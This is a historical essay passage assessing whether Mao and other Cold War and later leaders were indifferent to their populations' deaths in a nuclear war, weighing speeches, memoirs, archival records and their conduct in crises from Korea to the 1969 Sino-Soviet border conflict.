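The Soviet note-taker recorded laughter or a lively reaction at several of Mao's jokes that day, but nothing at the passage about war. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader at the time, recalled in memoirs he dictated in retirement that the hall went silent. He also remembered Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, complaining that Mao might be ready to lose half of his 600 million people, but that Czechoslovakia had only twelve million and would lose all of them. This was a good objection, because a leader can take comfort in the survivors only if the country is large enough to have some.

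According to Khrushchev, Mao said that China might lose more than 300 million people, that this was simply war, and that the Chinese would get to work producing more babies than ever. Neither transcribed version of the speech gives a number for Chinese deaths. Mao might have said it in private while he was in Moscow, or Khrushchev might have changed half of mankind to half of China, which comes to 300 million. By the time he dictated his memoirs, Khrushchev had spent years quarrelling with Mao.

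The same figure, 300 million, appears in an account of another conversation. The day after China's first nuclear test, UPI's *Mao's theory on atomic bomb* (1964) reported that Mao "is said to have" told a Yugoslav visitor to Beijing in 1957 that atomic bombs could not kill all the Chinese, and that many would be left even if 300 million were killed. UPI didn't name the visitor, and added that Mao had never said such a thing publicly. China and Yugoslavia had fallen out badly by 1958, so a Yugoslav source had reason to make Mao look reckless.

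The two accounts give the same number, which may mean that Mao used the line more than once or that both accounts repeat a single story. The first part of the UPI version, about China's large territory and population, is close to what he told the Finnish ambassador, so he plausibly said something of the kind. The evidence is still too weak to quote him as saying it. People who do quote it often attribute it to the Moscow speech, but the transcripts don't support that.

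### Two reports from 1958

In May 1958 Mao spoke several times to a congress of his own party. These speeches are especially useful evidence of his views because he had no foreigners there to impress. The sources are less satisfactory, because official editors did not check the texts, though Mao also had no chance to tidy them for the public. *Speeches At The Second Session Of The Eighth Party Congress* (1958) comes from a Red Guard publication called *Long Live Mao Zedong Thought*. The remarks of 17 May, *Remarks at the Second Meeting of the Eighth National Congress* (1958), come from a compilation with the same title that activists in Wuhan printed for internal circulation ten years later.

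In the version that circulated, Mao told the delegates that China had lost half its population or more several times in its history. He said nobody could know how many people would die in a nuclear war, because nobody had experience of one. The best outcome he described was half the world's population surviving, and the next best was a third. He said the survivors would recover within a few five-year plans, and that it was not a bad thing to get the end of capitalism and permanent peace in exchange.

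Mao had made the same argument in Moscow six months earlier. He was now repeating it to a domestic audience, so he is unlikely to have invented it for the benefit of foreign communists or the Americans. He may still have been exaggerating to toughen up his officials, because he was about to launch the Great Leap Forward, an ambitious drive to industrialise, and wanted them to be afraid of nothing. In his first speech to the congress, on 8 May, he had urged his comrades to break down superstition and get over their fears, including the fear of being a college professor.

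The other report comes from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who visited Beijing in secret in September 1958, while Chinese forces were shelling islands held by Chiang Kai-shek's government. In memoirs published thirty years later, Gromyko claimed that Mao had described a plan to him for a war with the United States. The Chinese army would retreat and draw American troops deep into the country, and the Soviet Union would then hit them with everything it had. Gromyko wrote that he was astonished and told Mao that Moscow would not agree.

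If that is accurate, it matters more than any of the speeches, because Mao was proposing to turn inhabited parts of China into a nuclear battlefield. But Chinese officials denied the story when it appeared, and a later Chinese account of the visit disputes Gromyko's version of what was said. Gromyko also placed the trip in August. A Soviet party letter written that September, when memories were fresh, describes a more limited proposal and attributes it to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier. Zhou had told Gromyko that the Soviet Union should stay out of the war if the Americans used only tactical nuclear weapons against China. That would have left China to absorb a nuclear attack alone, but the aim was to keep the war small, and the letter doesn't mention luring anyone into a trap. Gromyko's story is too doubtful to use as evidence of how Mao valued Chinese lives.

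### The quarrel of 1963

Mao's remarks became a public issue when the Soviet and Chinese parties turned on each other. In July 1963, as Soviet, American and British negotiators were about to agree on a partial nuclear test ban, the Soviet party published an open letter attacking the Chinese leaders. It quoted a 1960 Chinese article's promise that the victorious peoples would build a far higher civilisation on the ruins of imperialism. The Soviet party replied that an atomic bomb does not distinguish between imperialists and workers, and that because it destroys whole areas, it would kill millions of working people for every capitalist.

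The best argument anyone made against the Moscow speech on Mao's own terms was that nuclear weapons were unlikely to kill people according to class. Mao had imagined a war that killed half of mankind and ended imperialism. But the Soviet Union and its allies would have been among the main targets, so the dead would have included much of the socialist world. Nehru had told him in 1954 that the industrialised countries would suffer most, and by 1957 the Soviet Union was one of them.

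The Chinese government responded on 1 September by publishing Mao's edited version of the disputed passage, which mentioned an unnamed foreign statesman and a desire for peace, and accused Moscow of distorting his words. It said Mao had been considering the worst case and rejecting the claim that a nuclear war would end humanity. On 21 September the Soviet government published its own version, which included the statement that losing half of humanity would not be so bad.

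The Soviet quotation closely follows the record that has since come out of the Moscow archives, so it wasn't invented in 1963. The record doesn't independently confirm the wording, though, because the quotation presumably came from it. China's defence was partly fair. Even in the Soviet record, Mao introduces the subject as the worst case and says that others would be forcing the war on him, though he then goes further.

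### What Mao told Edgar Snow

In January 1965 Mao talked with Edgar Snow, an American journalist who had first interviewed him in the 1930s. Snow asked whether Mao still thought the bomb was a paper tiger. Mao replied that this had only been a figure of speech, and that of course the bomb could kill people. Snow also asked about reports that China feared nuclear war less than other countries because it would still have several hundred million people afterward. Mao said he didn't remember saying so, but might have.

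According to Snow, Mao did remember the conversation with Nehru. He recalled saying that China did not want a war, that one would be a catastrophe for the whole world, and that nobody could know how many people would die. He also recalled that Nehru had expected no government to be left to negotiate a peace, and that he had answered that new governments would replace the old ones.

What Mao told Snow about the conversation is much closer to the minutes than his account to the delegates in Moscow, which the minutes don't support. The Indian and Chinese versions both include the exchange about governments, and Mao now left out the remark about half of mankind. By then China had its own bomb and he was talking to an American, so he had reasons to sound responsible, but the minutes support what he told Snow.

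### Indifference or something else

Mao mostly expressed confidence that enough people would survive. He said so to Nehru, to the Finnish ambassador, in Moscow and at the party congress, and this is the least doubtful part of the record. He treated the population as able to grow back, so losing half of it would threaten neither the survival of the Chinese people nor the victory of socialism. For losses up to that size, the weight he placed on his own population would look very low. Nothing he said shows what he would have thought of a war that left no Chinese alive, unless one takes his joke about the solar system seriously.

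Mao also doubted some of what others predicted about nuclear war. In 1946 he doubted that one was likely. China-watchers consulted by UPI in 1964 thought this was still what he meant by "paper tiger", since each side would hold back for fear of retaliation. In 1955 he thought the American stockpile was too small to destroy China. These beliefs would have let him defy a nuclear threat even if he cared a good deal about the people under it. This explanation is weaker by the time he spoke in Moscow, where he himself suggested that 900 million people or more could die.

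Mao's repeated wish for peace need not mean that he minded the deaths, because he also had practical reasons to avoid war. In 1954 he said that a war would ruin the Five-Year Plan, and in 1957 that fifteen years of peace would bring enough steel to make the communist countries invincible. In the Moscow speech he also compared imperialism to the sun at five in the afternoon. Someone who expects to win by waiting has no reason to sacrifice half of mankind for victory, even if he places no value on those people. The phrase "very scary" is some evidence that he did mind, but it reached English through a Russian interpreter, and Mao then removed it.

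Mao said almost nothing in these remarks about his appetite for risk or his own safety. Strong observed that no stockpile of bombs could wipe out a government scattered among its people, but Mao didn't pursue the point. He also wasn't choosing between war and peace in any of these conversations. In Moscow he was imagining a war that someone else had forced on him, when the only choice left was whether to despair.

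## What Mao's conduct shows about his fear of nuclear war

Mao risked nothing by talking about nuclear war, but between 1950 and 1969 he also made several decisions that could have led to a nuclear attack on China, first by the United States and later by the Soviet Union.

A leader who did not care about any of the effects of a nuclear attack, including the deaths, the lost labour and the danger to himself, would act the same way however likely he thought an attack was. He would have no reason to hold his fire when American ships came into range, or to stop a battle early. A leader deterred by the threat would take risks when retaliation looked unlikely, limit the fighting to keep it unlikely, and back down when it began to look likely.

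If Mao behaved in the second way, he must have feared losing something, but not necessarily the population. A leader who cared about people for their own sake would protect even those who were of no use to him, including in peacetime. One who feared for his regime would protect the army, the factories and the Party leadership. One who feared mainly for himself would leave the capital.

### Korea and the Taiwan Strait

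When Mao sent his army into Korea in October 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none. The month before, he had told a government meeting that if the United States insisted on using atomic bombs, China would use hand grenades and look for the Americans' weak points.

Two versions of Mao's 2 October telegram to Stalin survive. In the Chinese version, Mao says that China will send troops and must expect the Americans to bomb its big cities and industrial centres. The historian Shen Zhihua compared this with the version in the Soviet archives, in which Mao wants to hold back because intervention could bring open war with the United States, ruin China's plans for reconstruction and leave many people discontented when they had barely recovered from the last war. Shen argues that Mao drafted the Chinese version but never sent it because his colleagues were still divided.

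Mao clearly saw American bombing as a serious harm. But in the message Stalin received, he mentioned the people's suffering only to explain why they would be discontented. That concerns their usefulness as supporters of a new government (k) more than their lives (w).

Mao sent troops into Korea even though Stalin had put off sending air cover. He called them volunteers to avoid a formal war with the United States, and he kept the ground fighting inside Korea. His eldest son, Mao Anying, served at the army's headquarters and died in an American air raid in November 1950, so Mao had not kept his own family out of danger.

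Historians disagree about why Mao accepted the risk of intervening in Korea. Zhang Shu Guang, in *Mao's Military Romanticism* (1995), stresses Mao's belief that brave, well-motivated soldiers could beat a better-equipped army, which suggests he expected the war to go well. Shen gives more weight to the alliance with Moscow, which Mao feared losing if he let North Korea fall. In his account, Mao thought staying out would be worse than fighting. Neither explanation requires Mao to have been indifferent to Chinese deaths.

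In September 1954 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an island just off the coast that Chiang Kai-shek's forces held. The following March, President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against military targets as one would use a bullet. In April Zhou Enlai offered talks, and the shelling soon died down. Gordon Chang and He Di, who studied Chinese sources for a 1993 article, doubted that the nuclear threat had worked. They argued that Mao had not been planning to invade Jinmen at that point, and that Chinese leaders did not realise how close to war Washington thought it was. If so, the threat may not have prevented an invasion.

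The evidence from 1958 is better. On 23 August that year, Chinese guns fired tens of thousands of shells at the same island. Ye Fei, who commanded the shelling, recalled in his memoirs that Mao had asked him beforehand whether he could avoid killing the Americans stationed there. When American warships began escorting Chiang's supply ships in September, Mao ordered Ye to fire only on Chiang's ships, and not to shoot back even if the Americans fired first. Ye found this so strange that he asked for confirmation. Mao would have had no reason to give that order if he didn't mind a war with the United States.

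That September, Mao also told a state conference that he hadn't expected the bombardment to cause such a storm. He thought international tension was useful for mobilising people at home, and he had just launched the Great Leap Forward. He seems to have wanted limited danger and got more than he planned. In October he suspended the shelling without taking the island.

### Building a small arsenal

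In early October 1954 Mao asked Khrushchev for help with an atomic bomb, and Khrushchev advised him to concentrate on the economy, according to a study of Soviet nuclear aid by Shen and Xia Yafeng. Three weeks later Mao told Nehru that China had only just begun research, had no money and "cannot possibly undertake it now", according to the Indian minutes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. In January 1955 he and his senior colleagues decided to build a bomb anyway. About two weeks later, he assured the Finnish ambassador that American atom bombs could not annihilate China.

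Mao's private decisions suggest more respect for nuclear weapons than his remarks to foreigners do. In April 1956 he told the Politburo that China needed the bomb if it didn't want others to bully it. This suggests that he feared nuclear threats, but he may have feared having to give in to them rather than the deaths a nuclear war would cause.

On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. The government also said it had built the bomb to protect the Chinese people from American nuclear threats. Neither statement is strong evidence about Mao's values, because the announcement was meant for the world to read, and using a tiny arsenal first against a superpower would have been suicidal anyway. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds, however,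 that China still holds to the promise, although Chinese interest has grown in tactical weapons and in launching a counterstrike on early warning of an attack.

Mao's choice of a small force is harder to explain. For more than three decades after 1964, according to Fravel and Medeiros in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, China did not build enough forces or develop the doctrine to overcome its vulnerability to an American or Soviet first strike. One might expect a country that feared a nuclear attack to hurry to build weapons that could survive it. Indifference could explain the delay, since a ruler who doesn't mind losing cities has less reason to pay to protect them.

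Fravel and Medeiros give two other explanations. China's leaders believed the ability to retaliate with a few weapons was enough to deter an attack, and political and organisational obstacles held back new thinking about strategy. Their account fits the dates better. Mao died in 1976, and his callousness can't explain why the vulnerability lasted for nearly two more decades, including years when his successors had the money and skill to reduce it.

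A few surviving Chinese missiles could deter Washington or Moscow only if leaders there minded losing a few cities, as McGeorge Bundy said they would. Wu Riqiang describes two views on whether such a force deterred anyone. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could disarm China, while Avery Goldstein argued that an attacker could never be sure of destroying every weapon and that this doubt was enough to deter it.

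The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) takes a much harsher view of Mao, describing his approach to nuclear war as "almost glibly sanguine". In its account, China's nuclear policy became sober and cautious only under Deng Xiaoping. Its description of Mao fits some of what he said, but it fits his policy less well, because both the no-first-use promise and the small arsenal date from his time.

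Mao spent far more on moving industry inland than one would expect from someone who thought nuclear weapons were paper tigers. In April 1964 the General Staff warned that too many of China's factories, people and railway junctions were in a few large cities, where a surprise attack could destroy them. That year Mao began the Third Front, a programme to build steel mills, arms factories and railways in the mountains of the interior. American escalation in Vietnam made the programme more urgent, and by 1980 it had taken roughly two fifths of the state's construction budget. It was extremely inefficient because trucks and trains had to haul everything through the mountains. Mao was willing to slow China's growth so that the country could keep fighting after losing its coastal cities. But the programme was mainly meant to save industrial capacity, and most people in the coastal cities stayed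 where they were.

### The border conflict of 1969

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had become the more likely attacker. The CIA estimated that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a first strike could have destroyed. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) reconstructs what happened next from Chinese and Russian memoirs, histories and documents.

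On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crossed the ice to Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both China and the Soviet Union claimed, and hid in foxholes. In the morning, 20 or 30 Chinese border guards marched towards the island in plain view, shouting Maoist slogans. Soviet guards came out to turn them back. The front row of the Chinese guards, who seemed unarmed, scattered, and the row behind opened fire. About 30 Soviet guards died.

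Mao had approved the ambush. The Soviet Union had been building up forces along the border and had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August. Mao apparently wanted to deter Moscow from putting more pressure on China. He and his commanders strictly limited the operation. The General Staff told the troops to fight quickly, avoid entanglement and withdraw after winning. Zhou said this was a local border war that China did not want to expand. When Soviet forces struck back on 15 March with tanks, aircraft and about 10,000 artillery rounds, Mao reportedly told the army to stop fighting. A week later he told Zhou to prepare for negotiations.

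Gerson concludes that nuclear weapons apparently played no part in Mao's decision to attack. Mao may not have cared what Soviet missiles could do to China, or it may not have occurred to him that Moscow would consider using them over a river island. His later behaviour supports the second explanation.

The Soviet government hinted at a nuclear attack in newspapers and Mandarin radio broadcasts, then denied having done so, and never threatened one openly. In one broadcast, it boasted of rockets with practically unlimited range and pointed out that Mao had nothing to match them. In another, on 17 March, it warned that China could only let "billions of people die undefended". Chinese leaders hardly reacted. Zhou told Mao in early April that the Soviets were making an empty show of strength. When Moscow proposed border talks that month, Beijing promised an answer and added, "please calm down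 a little and do not get excited".

As late as July, four senior marshals reported that the Soviets were unlikely to start a major war soon, and Mao agreed. China's leaders changed their minds in August. On 13 August, Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the western border. Five days later, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Moscow had also put similar questions to foreign communist parties. On 27 August the CIA's director, Richard Helms, told the press about the questions to the foreign parties but not about the one in Washington.

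China reacted the same day. The leadership set up a group under Zhou to plan the evacuation of cities and the dispersal of important industries, and told people in the major cities to dig air-raid shelters and store necessities. HistoryNet describes factories moving into the mountains and the start of a huge underground city beneath Beijing. Officials in Washington also speculated that the Soviet Union might attack Chinese nuclear facilities, according to American documents published by the National Security Archive (2001).

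In September Mao agreed to let Zhou meet the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport. Zhou told Kosygin that the Soviets knew how limited China's nuclear weapons were and that China was busy with problems at home. But he said that if the Soviet Union bombed its nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and would fight to the end.

China was threatening to answer a nuclear strike with a long conventional war, because its leaders did not trust their few missiles to deter anyone. Mao had told an Australian communist the previous November that China was still, in a sense, a non-nuclear power. Official statements now warned that 700 million Chinese people would rise up against an invader. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the Politburo was terrified of an invasion by millions of Chinese. Because this deterrent depended on a large population,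 Mao had a reason to keep most Chinese people alive even if he didn't value their lives for their own sake.

Agreeing to talk did not calm the Chinese leaders. They noticed that Kosygin had never ruled out a nuclear strike, and began to suspect that his visit had been cover for one. Lin Biao, the defence minister, expected an attack on 1 October, China's National Day, and proposed emptying a reservoir near Beijing so that the Soviets could not blow up its dam. Zhou opposed this because it would have flooded dozens of communities downstream.

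When no attack came on 1 October, Mao and Lin decided it would come with the Soviet negotiators, whose plane they thought might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao said it was not good to have all the central leaders in Beijing, because "one atom bomb would kill many". He suggested they disperse, and on 14 October the Party told its senior leaders to leave before the 20th. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, while others moved into fortified shelters west of the capital. On 18 October, without asking Mao first, Lin ordered China's nuclear forces to prepare for launch, the only time they are known to have been on full alert. The plane landed safely, and the talks began on 20 October.

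Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make an opponent act rather than refrain from acting. The success was small, since Mao had already been willing to talk in March and gave up no territory in October. Beijing had also learned in early September that President Nixon wanted better relations with China, and talks with Moscow might make him more eager.

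Still, these events are very hard to reconcile with total indifference to nuclear war. Zhenbao was worth about as much in October as in March, and there is no reason to think Mao's values had changed, but he had come to think a Soviet attack was more likely. He ignored the nuclear hints while he thought they were empty and acted on them once he believed them, whereas a leader with nothing to lose would have ignored them throughout.

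### The famine

Mao's peacetime decisions are better evidence of how he valued ordinary people, because he was in no personal danger when he made them. The worst of them led to the famine of 1958 to 1962. The Great Leap Forward forced peasants into huge communes and took many of them away from farming to make steel and dig canals. Local officials were under pressure to report large harvests, so they greatly overstated them, and the state based its share of grain on the false figures. In 1959 it collected roughly 40 percent of a much smaller harvest and exported about 4 million tonnes.

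Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely. Those that stay close to official Chinese statistics range from 15 to 18 million. In the 1980s, the American demographers Ansley Coale and Judith Banister estimated about 27 million and 30 million respectively. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million in his book *Tombstone*, and the historian Frank Dikötter put the total at 45 million or more in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010). A few writers in China argue for fewer than 5 million, but most demographers reject this. The estimates differ mainly because officials failed to record many deaths and nobody knows exactly how many people would have died in normal years. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda criticised Dikötter for assuming too low a normal death rate, which makes the famine's toll look higher.

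Even the lowest mainstream estimate is a very large number of people for a government to kill through its own policies. What we can infer about w from these deaths depends on what Mao knew. Dikötter's most quoted evidence comes from the minutes of a March 1959 meeting in Shanghai, where Mao said that when there was not enough to eat, it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the other half could eat their fill. If he meant this literally, he was accepting mass starvation as a policy.

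Critics, including the historian Anthony Garnaut, replied that Dikötter had taken the words out of context. The meeting was discussing industrial plans, and Mao was arguing that the government should cut some construction projects so that the rest would get enough materials. On this reading, the people were a metaphor for projects. This reading is more convincing because it fits what the speakers before and after him were discussing. The metaphor is still chilling, but it wasn't an order to let anyone starve.

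Mao's conduct during the famine supports the case against him even without the quotation. He received reports of hunger in the spring of 1959. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap in a private letter to him. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against people who shared Peng's views, which gave officials a strong reason to hide what was happening in the villages. The government kept taking too much grain for another year. It retreated in late 1960, after investigators reported mass deaths in places such as Xinyang, and began importing grain in 1961.

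Mao's conduct during the famine suggests that he placed very little value on his people's lives, but indifference can't be the whole explanation. The famine wrecked the economy he was trying to build and killed peasants he needed to grow grain and dig canals. Even a ruler who cared only about their labour should have changed course sooner if he had understood the situation. So Mao must also have disbelieved the bad news, or been too stubborn or too worried about his authority to act on it. Because he punished people who told him the truth, he was largely to blame for his own ignorance.

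### The population, the regime or himself

Mao took more than a year to respond properly when peasants were starving, but in October 1969 he took only days to get China's leaders out of Beijing. This suggests that he valued the leadership far more than he valued ordinary people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his subordinates hid the famine from him and talked constantly about a Soviet attack.

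The orders of August 1969 provided for evacuations and shelters for civilians, but they also covered industry and the army. A leader would have given much the same orders whether he wanted to save people for their own sake or to keep his workers and soldiers alive for a long war. In Gerson's account, the clearest case of someone putting ordinary people's lives ahead of a military precaution is Zhou's decision not to empty the reservoir.

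Mao said he left Beijing because one bomb could kill many leaders. Spreading them across several cities makes sense as a way to keep a government going after an attack, and a man worried only about himself could have left alone. But the plan protected Mao above all, and he probably saw little difference between his own survival and the revolution's. Both come under direct loss, L, so the difference hardly matters for deterring him.

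It is also unclear what China's reaction to Soviet threats shows about Mao. Beijing dismissed the broadcast about billions of deaths but was alarmed by questions about bombing its nuclear sites. A leader who cared more about his weapons than his people would react this way, but so would one who cared about both and saw that Moscow might plausibly carry out only the second threat.

Historians with access to Chinese material have mostly explained Mao's conduct in 1969 without supposing that he was indifferent to war. Lorenz Lüthi, whose book *The Sino-Soviet Split* emphasises ideology, is one of several who think Mao miscalculated, expecting a short, sharp ambush to keep the Soviets quiet. Internal documents still offer limited evidence of his motives. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* introduces fifteen translated Chinese documents from 1968 and 1969 as useful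 clues rather than complete answers.

Brezhnev brought up Mao's "half of mankind" speech at a conference of communist parties in June 1969, and a few days later Radio Moscow told Chinese listeners that the Maoists did not care about the future of hundreds of millions of working people. The famine suggests that this was close to the truth. Yet within four months the Soviet government had gotten Mao to negotiate, mainly by making him believe that it might bomb his nuclear installations.

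## Other governments believed indifferent to their people's deaths

American officials in the early 1960s had heard versions of what Mao said about surviving a nuclear war, but they couldn't know that he had ordered his gunners in 1958 not to fire on American ships, so his speeches alarmed them more than his caution reassured them. People have since described Soviet, Cuban, Iranian and Russian leaders as similarly indifferent to their people's deaths, usually because of something a leader said or because the country had already endured an enormous number of deaths.

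### Washington and the Chinese bomb

According to an American record of the conversation, President Kennedy told the French culture minister, André Malraux, in January 1963 that the Chinese would be prepared to sacrifice hundreds of millions of their own lives for an aggressive policy because they valued human life less. Kennedy's claim concerns the value weight, w, but he applied it to a whole people rather than to the few men who would decide.

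Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the Kennedy administration responded to its fear of a Chinese bomb. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought the first Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA that the President thought a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Sees Chinese Threat* quotes Kennedy's public warning that August of "a potentially more dangerous situation than any we have faced" since the Second World War if China got the bomb and kept its present attitude. He added that the Russians at least pursued their aims with "some caution".

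If retaliation could not restrain Mao, the only safe course was to keep him from getting the bomb. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to put pressure on China, from propaganda and sabotage to a blockade and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected Chinese target. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force "unrealistic" because China might sign a test ban under duress and then break it. In September Chiang Kai-shek's son proposed flying in commandos, but Kennedy wondered whether the Chinese would shoot down the planes. In December the Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air strikes, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested considering nuclear strikes.

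In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or let the United States do it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He predicted that the bomb would make China "more restrained", because the countries that shouted loudest were the ones that didn't have it. He said this even though he had heard Mao's Moscow speech in person. He also had political reasons to play down the danger, since news of a plot against another communist state would have damaged him badly.

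Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, made much the same forecast in a study he circulated that October. He expected China to be within range of American weapons while most of the United States stayed out of China's reach. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) quotes his view that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove "this basic asymmetry". He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study from the same month also recognised that the bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent. If China's government wanted a deterrent, it was presumably afraid of losing something.

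Most of Johnson's argument would hold even for a ruler with a value weight of zero. He had in mind an American attack on Chinese forces, and his superior, Walt Rostow, expected China to become more cautious in order to preserve a small nuclear force. A ruler's forces count as direct loss, L, so neither man had to assume that Mao would care about deaths in Shanghai. George Rathjens, an arms-control official, later objected that losing two or three of its biggest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He may have been right, but his objection concerned how much each country depended on its cities, and Johnson's argument did not rest on the loss of cities.

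Johnson also studied whether to attack. In April 1964 he concluded that destroying China's nuclear plants would delay its weapons program by perhaps four or five years, and that China would probably rebuild them underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the CIA might not have found all the targets. The last worry was justified, because the CIA wrongly expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and mistook a facility at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, which a raid on Baotou alone would have left intact. Johnson described the Lanzhou plant as "possibly incompleteable" three months after it had begun producing weapons-grade material.

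On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test go ahead rather than attack without provocation, and the President agreed. He was running for election as the peace candidate and didn't want a war with China over Vietnam. He also had no partner for an attack, and when Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador ten days later, the ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted. None of these reasons depended on how much Mao cared about Chinese lives.

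China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. Burr and Richelson point out that no onslaught on China's neighbours followed, despite Mao's "cavalier rhetoric", and that the CIA and State Department analysts who predicted caution were more accurate than Kennedy and Bundy. Gavin, in *Blasts from the Past*, calls the China of 1964 "a far more terrifying" threat than Saddam Hussein's Iraq, and argues that George W. Bush's administration discarded the lessons of the earlier case. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* similarly argues that responses to nuclear proliferation, including preventive war, have grown while the dangers seem to have shrunk. An article in the history magazine *Origins* compares China with North Korea and favours patient deterrence over an attack.

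The comparison is a useful check on alarming rhetoric, since few later leaders have talked about nuclear war as freely as Mao did. But it is only one case, and Robert Johnson was confident partly because the United States could destroy a small arsenal, though not the Soviet Union's.

### Pipes and the Soviet war dead

In 1976 Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led a panel of outside experts whom the CIA had invited to challenge its estimates of Soviet strategy. In July 1977 he published an article in *Commentary* called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". Much of it concerned Soviet military doctrine, which he said treated nuclear weapons as a means of winning a war, not only of deterring one. He also wrote that the Soviet Union had lost 20 million of its 170 million people in the Second World War, or about 12 percent, and had come out stronger.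 Allowing for population growth, he argued, it could now lose 30 million and be no worse off than in 1945. It could therefore lose everyone in its largest cities, provided that the "essential cadres" survived.

He added that a country that had lost perhaps 60 million people since 1914 to wars, famine and purges must have a different idea of unacceptable damage from one that had lost 650,000 in all its wars.

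Even if the arithmetic is right, it doesn't show that American threats were too small. McNamara's memorandum of December 1964 called for killing 55 million people, nearly twice the loss that Pipes thought the Soviet Union could absorb. Pipes's argument therefore relied on civil defence to reduce the deaths, and he and others stressed the Soviet shelter programme.

The inference from past deaths to present values is weaker still. Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the alternative to fighting was conquest, so Soviet leaders did not choose to trade 20 million lives for some gain. Surviving that war could have made them more afraid of another catastrophe. The famines and purges are better evidence, because Stalin caused them in peacetime, but he had been dead for 24 years when Pipes was writing. Pipes's condition about the cadres also concerns how much Soviet leaders valued their officials,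 which is separate from w. If they thought the state could carry on as long as its officials survived, they would mind losing those officials, and American planners were already starting to consider how to threaten them.

Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, replied in *International Security* in 1978. He had read the Soviet General Staff's confidential journal as well as its officers' published work, and he found that Soviet military leaders recognised mutual deterrence and did not expect to escape retaliation. He thought their talk of victory owed a lot to ideology and the need to keep up morale. The same year, the CIA concluded that Soviet civil defence shelters could save many leaders and, given enough warning, a great many civilians. But it also concluded that Soviet leaders couldn't count on this, and that civil defence was unlikely to make them more willing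 to risk a nuclear war.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American researchers interviewed its retired generals and officials. One of them, General Andrian Danilevich, described a 1972 exercise in which the General Staff told the leadership that an American first strike would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of Soviet industry. Leonid Brezhnev then had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich remembered that Brezhnev was pale and trembling, and asked his defence minister several times whether anything real would happen.

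This account is one man's recollection twenty years later, and it doesn't show whether Brezhnev was afraid for 80 million people or for the state and himself. The interviews also partly support Pipes, because the generals confirmed that they had seriously prepared to fight a nuclear war. But an army can prepare for a war that its leaders fear, and Brezhnev seems to have dreaded nuclear war.

### Castro's letter

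During the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro expressed his willingness to accept a nuclear war in a letter to Khrushchev. He wrote it on the night of 26 October 1962, when he expected an American attack within one to three days. If the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He said that would be the moment to remove the danger for good, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be".

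Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a first strike. He answered on 30 October that it would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned. Castro replied the next day that he had suggested attacking only after an invasion. He also insisted that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, yet had not asked the Soviet Union to back down. Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, he told McNamara that he would have agreed to use nuclear weapons against an invasion and had assumed that Cuba would disappear.

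Castro apparently believed that an invasion would lead to nuclear war whatever he advised. If so, he expected the same deaths with or without a first strike, and striking first at least promised to hurt the enemy more. His advice therefore does not show that he put no value on Cuban lives. He also expected to die himself, so threats of direct loss could do little to deter him.

That defence applies better to the letter than to his later remarks. Before any invasion, Castro could have asked Khrushchev to take the missiles away, or offered the Americans terms. He preferred to risk the lives of about seven million people for their country's independence and his revolution. Most of them had no say. A leader can consider such deaths a terrible loss and still think the cause worth it, and Castro did write of men "willing to die with supreme dignity". In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg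 that, knowing what he now knew, it hadn't been worth it.

Khrushchev made the decision, and he withdrew the missiles. He also took home the short-range nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union had at first meant to leave for the Cubans.

### Iran as a "martyr state"

The usual worry about a callous leader is that w is close to zero. Some writers on Iran have suggested that its rulers have a negative w, because they believe that the faithful who die in a holy war go to paradise. A larger threat would then deter them less. Bernard Lewis, a historian of the Middle East, made this argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2006. He wrote that for people who shared President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's beliefs about the end of the world, mutual assured destruction was "an inducement". He suggested that Iran might be planning something for 22 August, a date with religious significance, but the day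 passed without incident.

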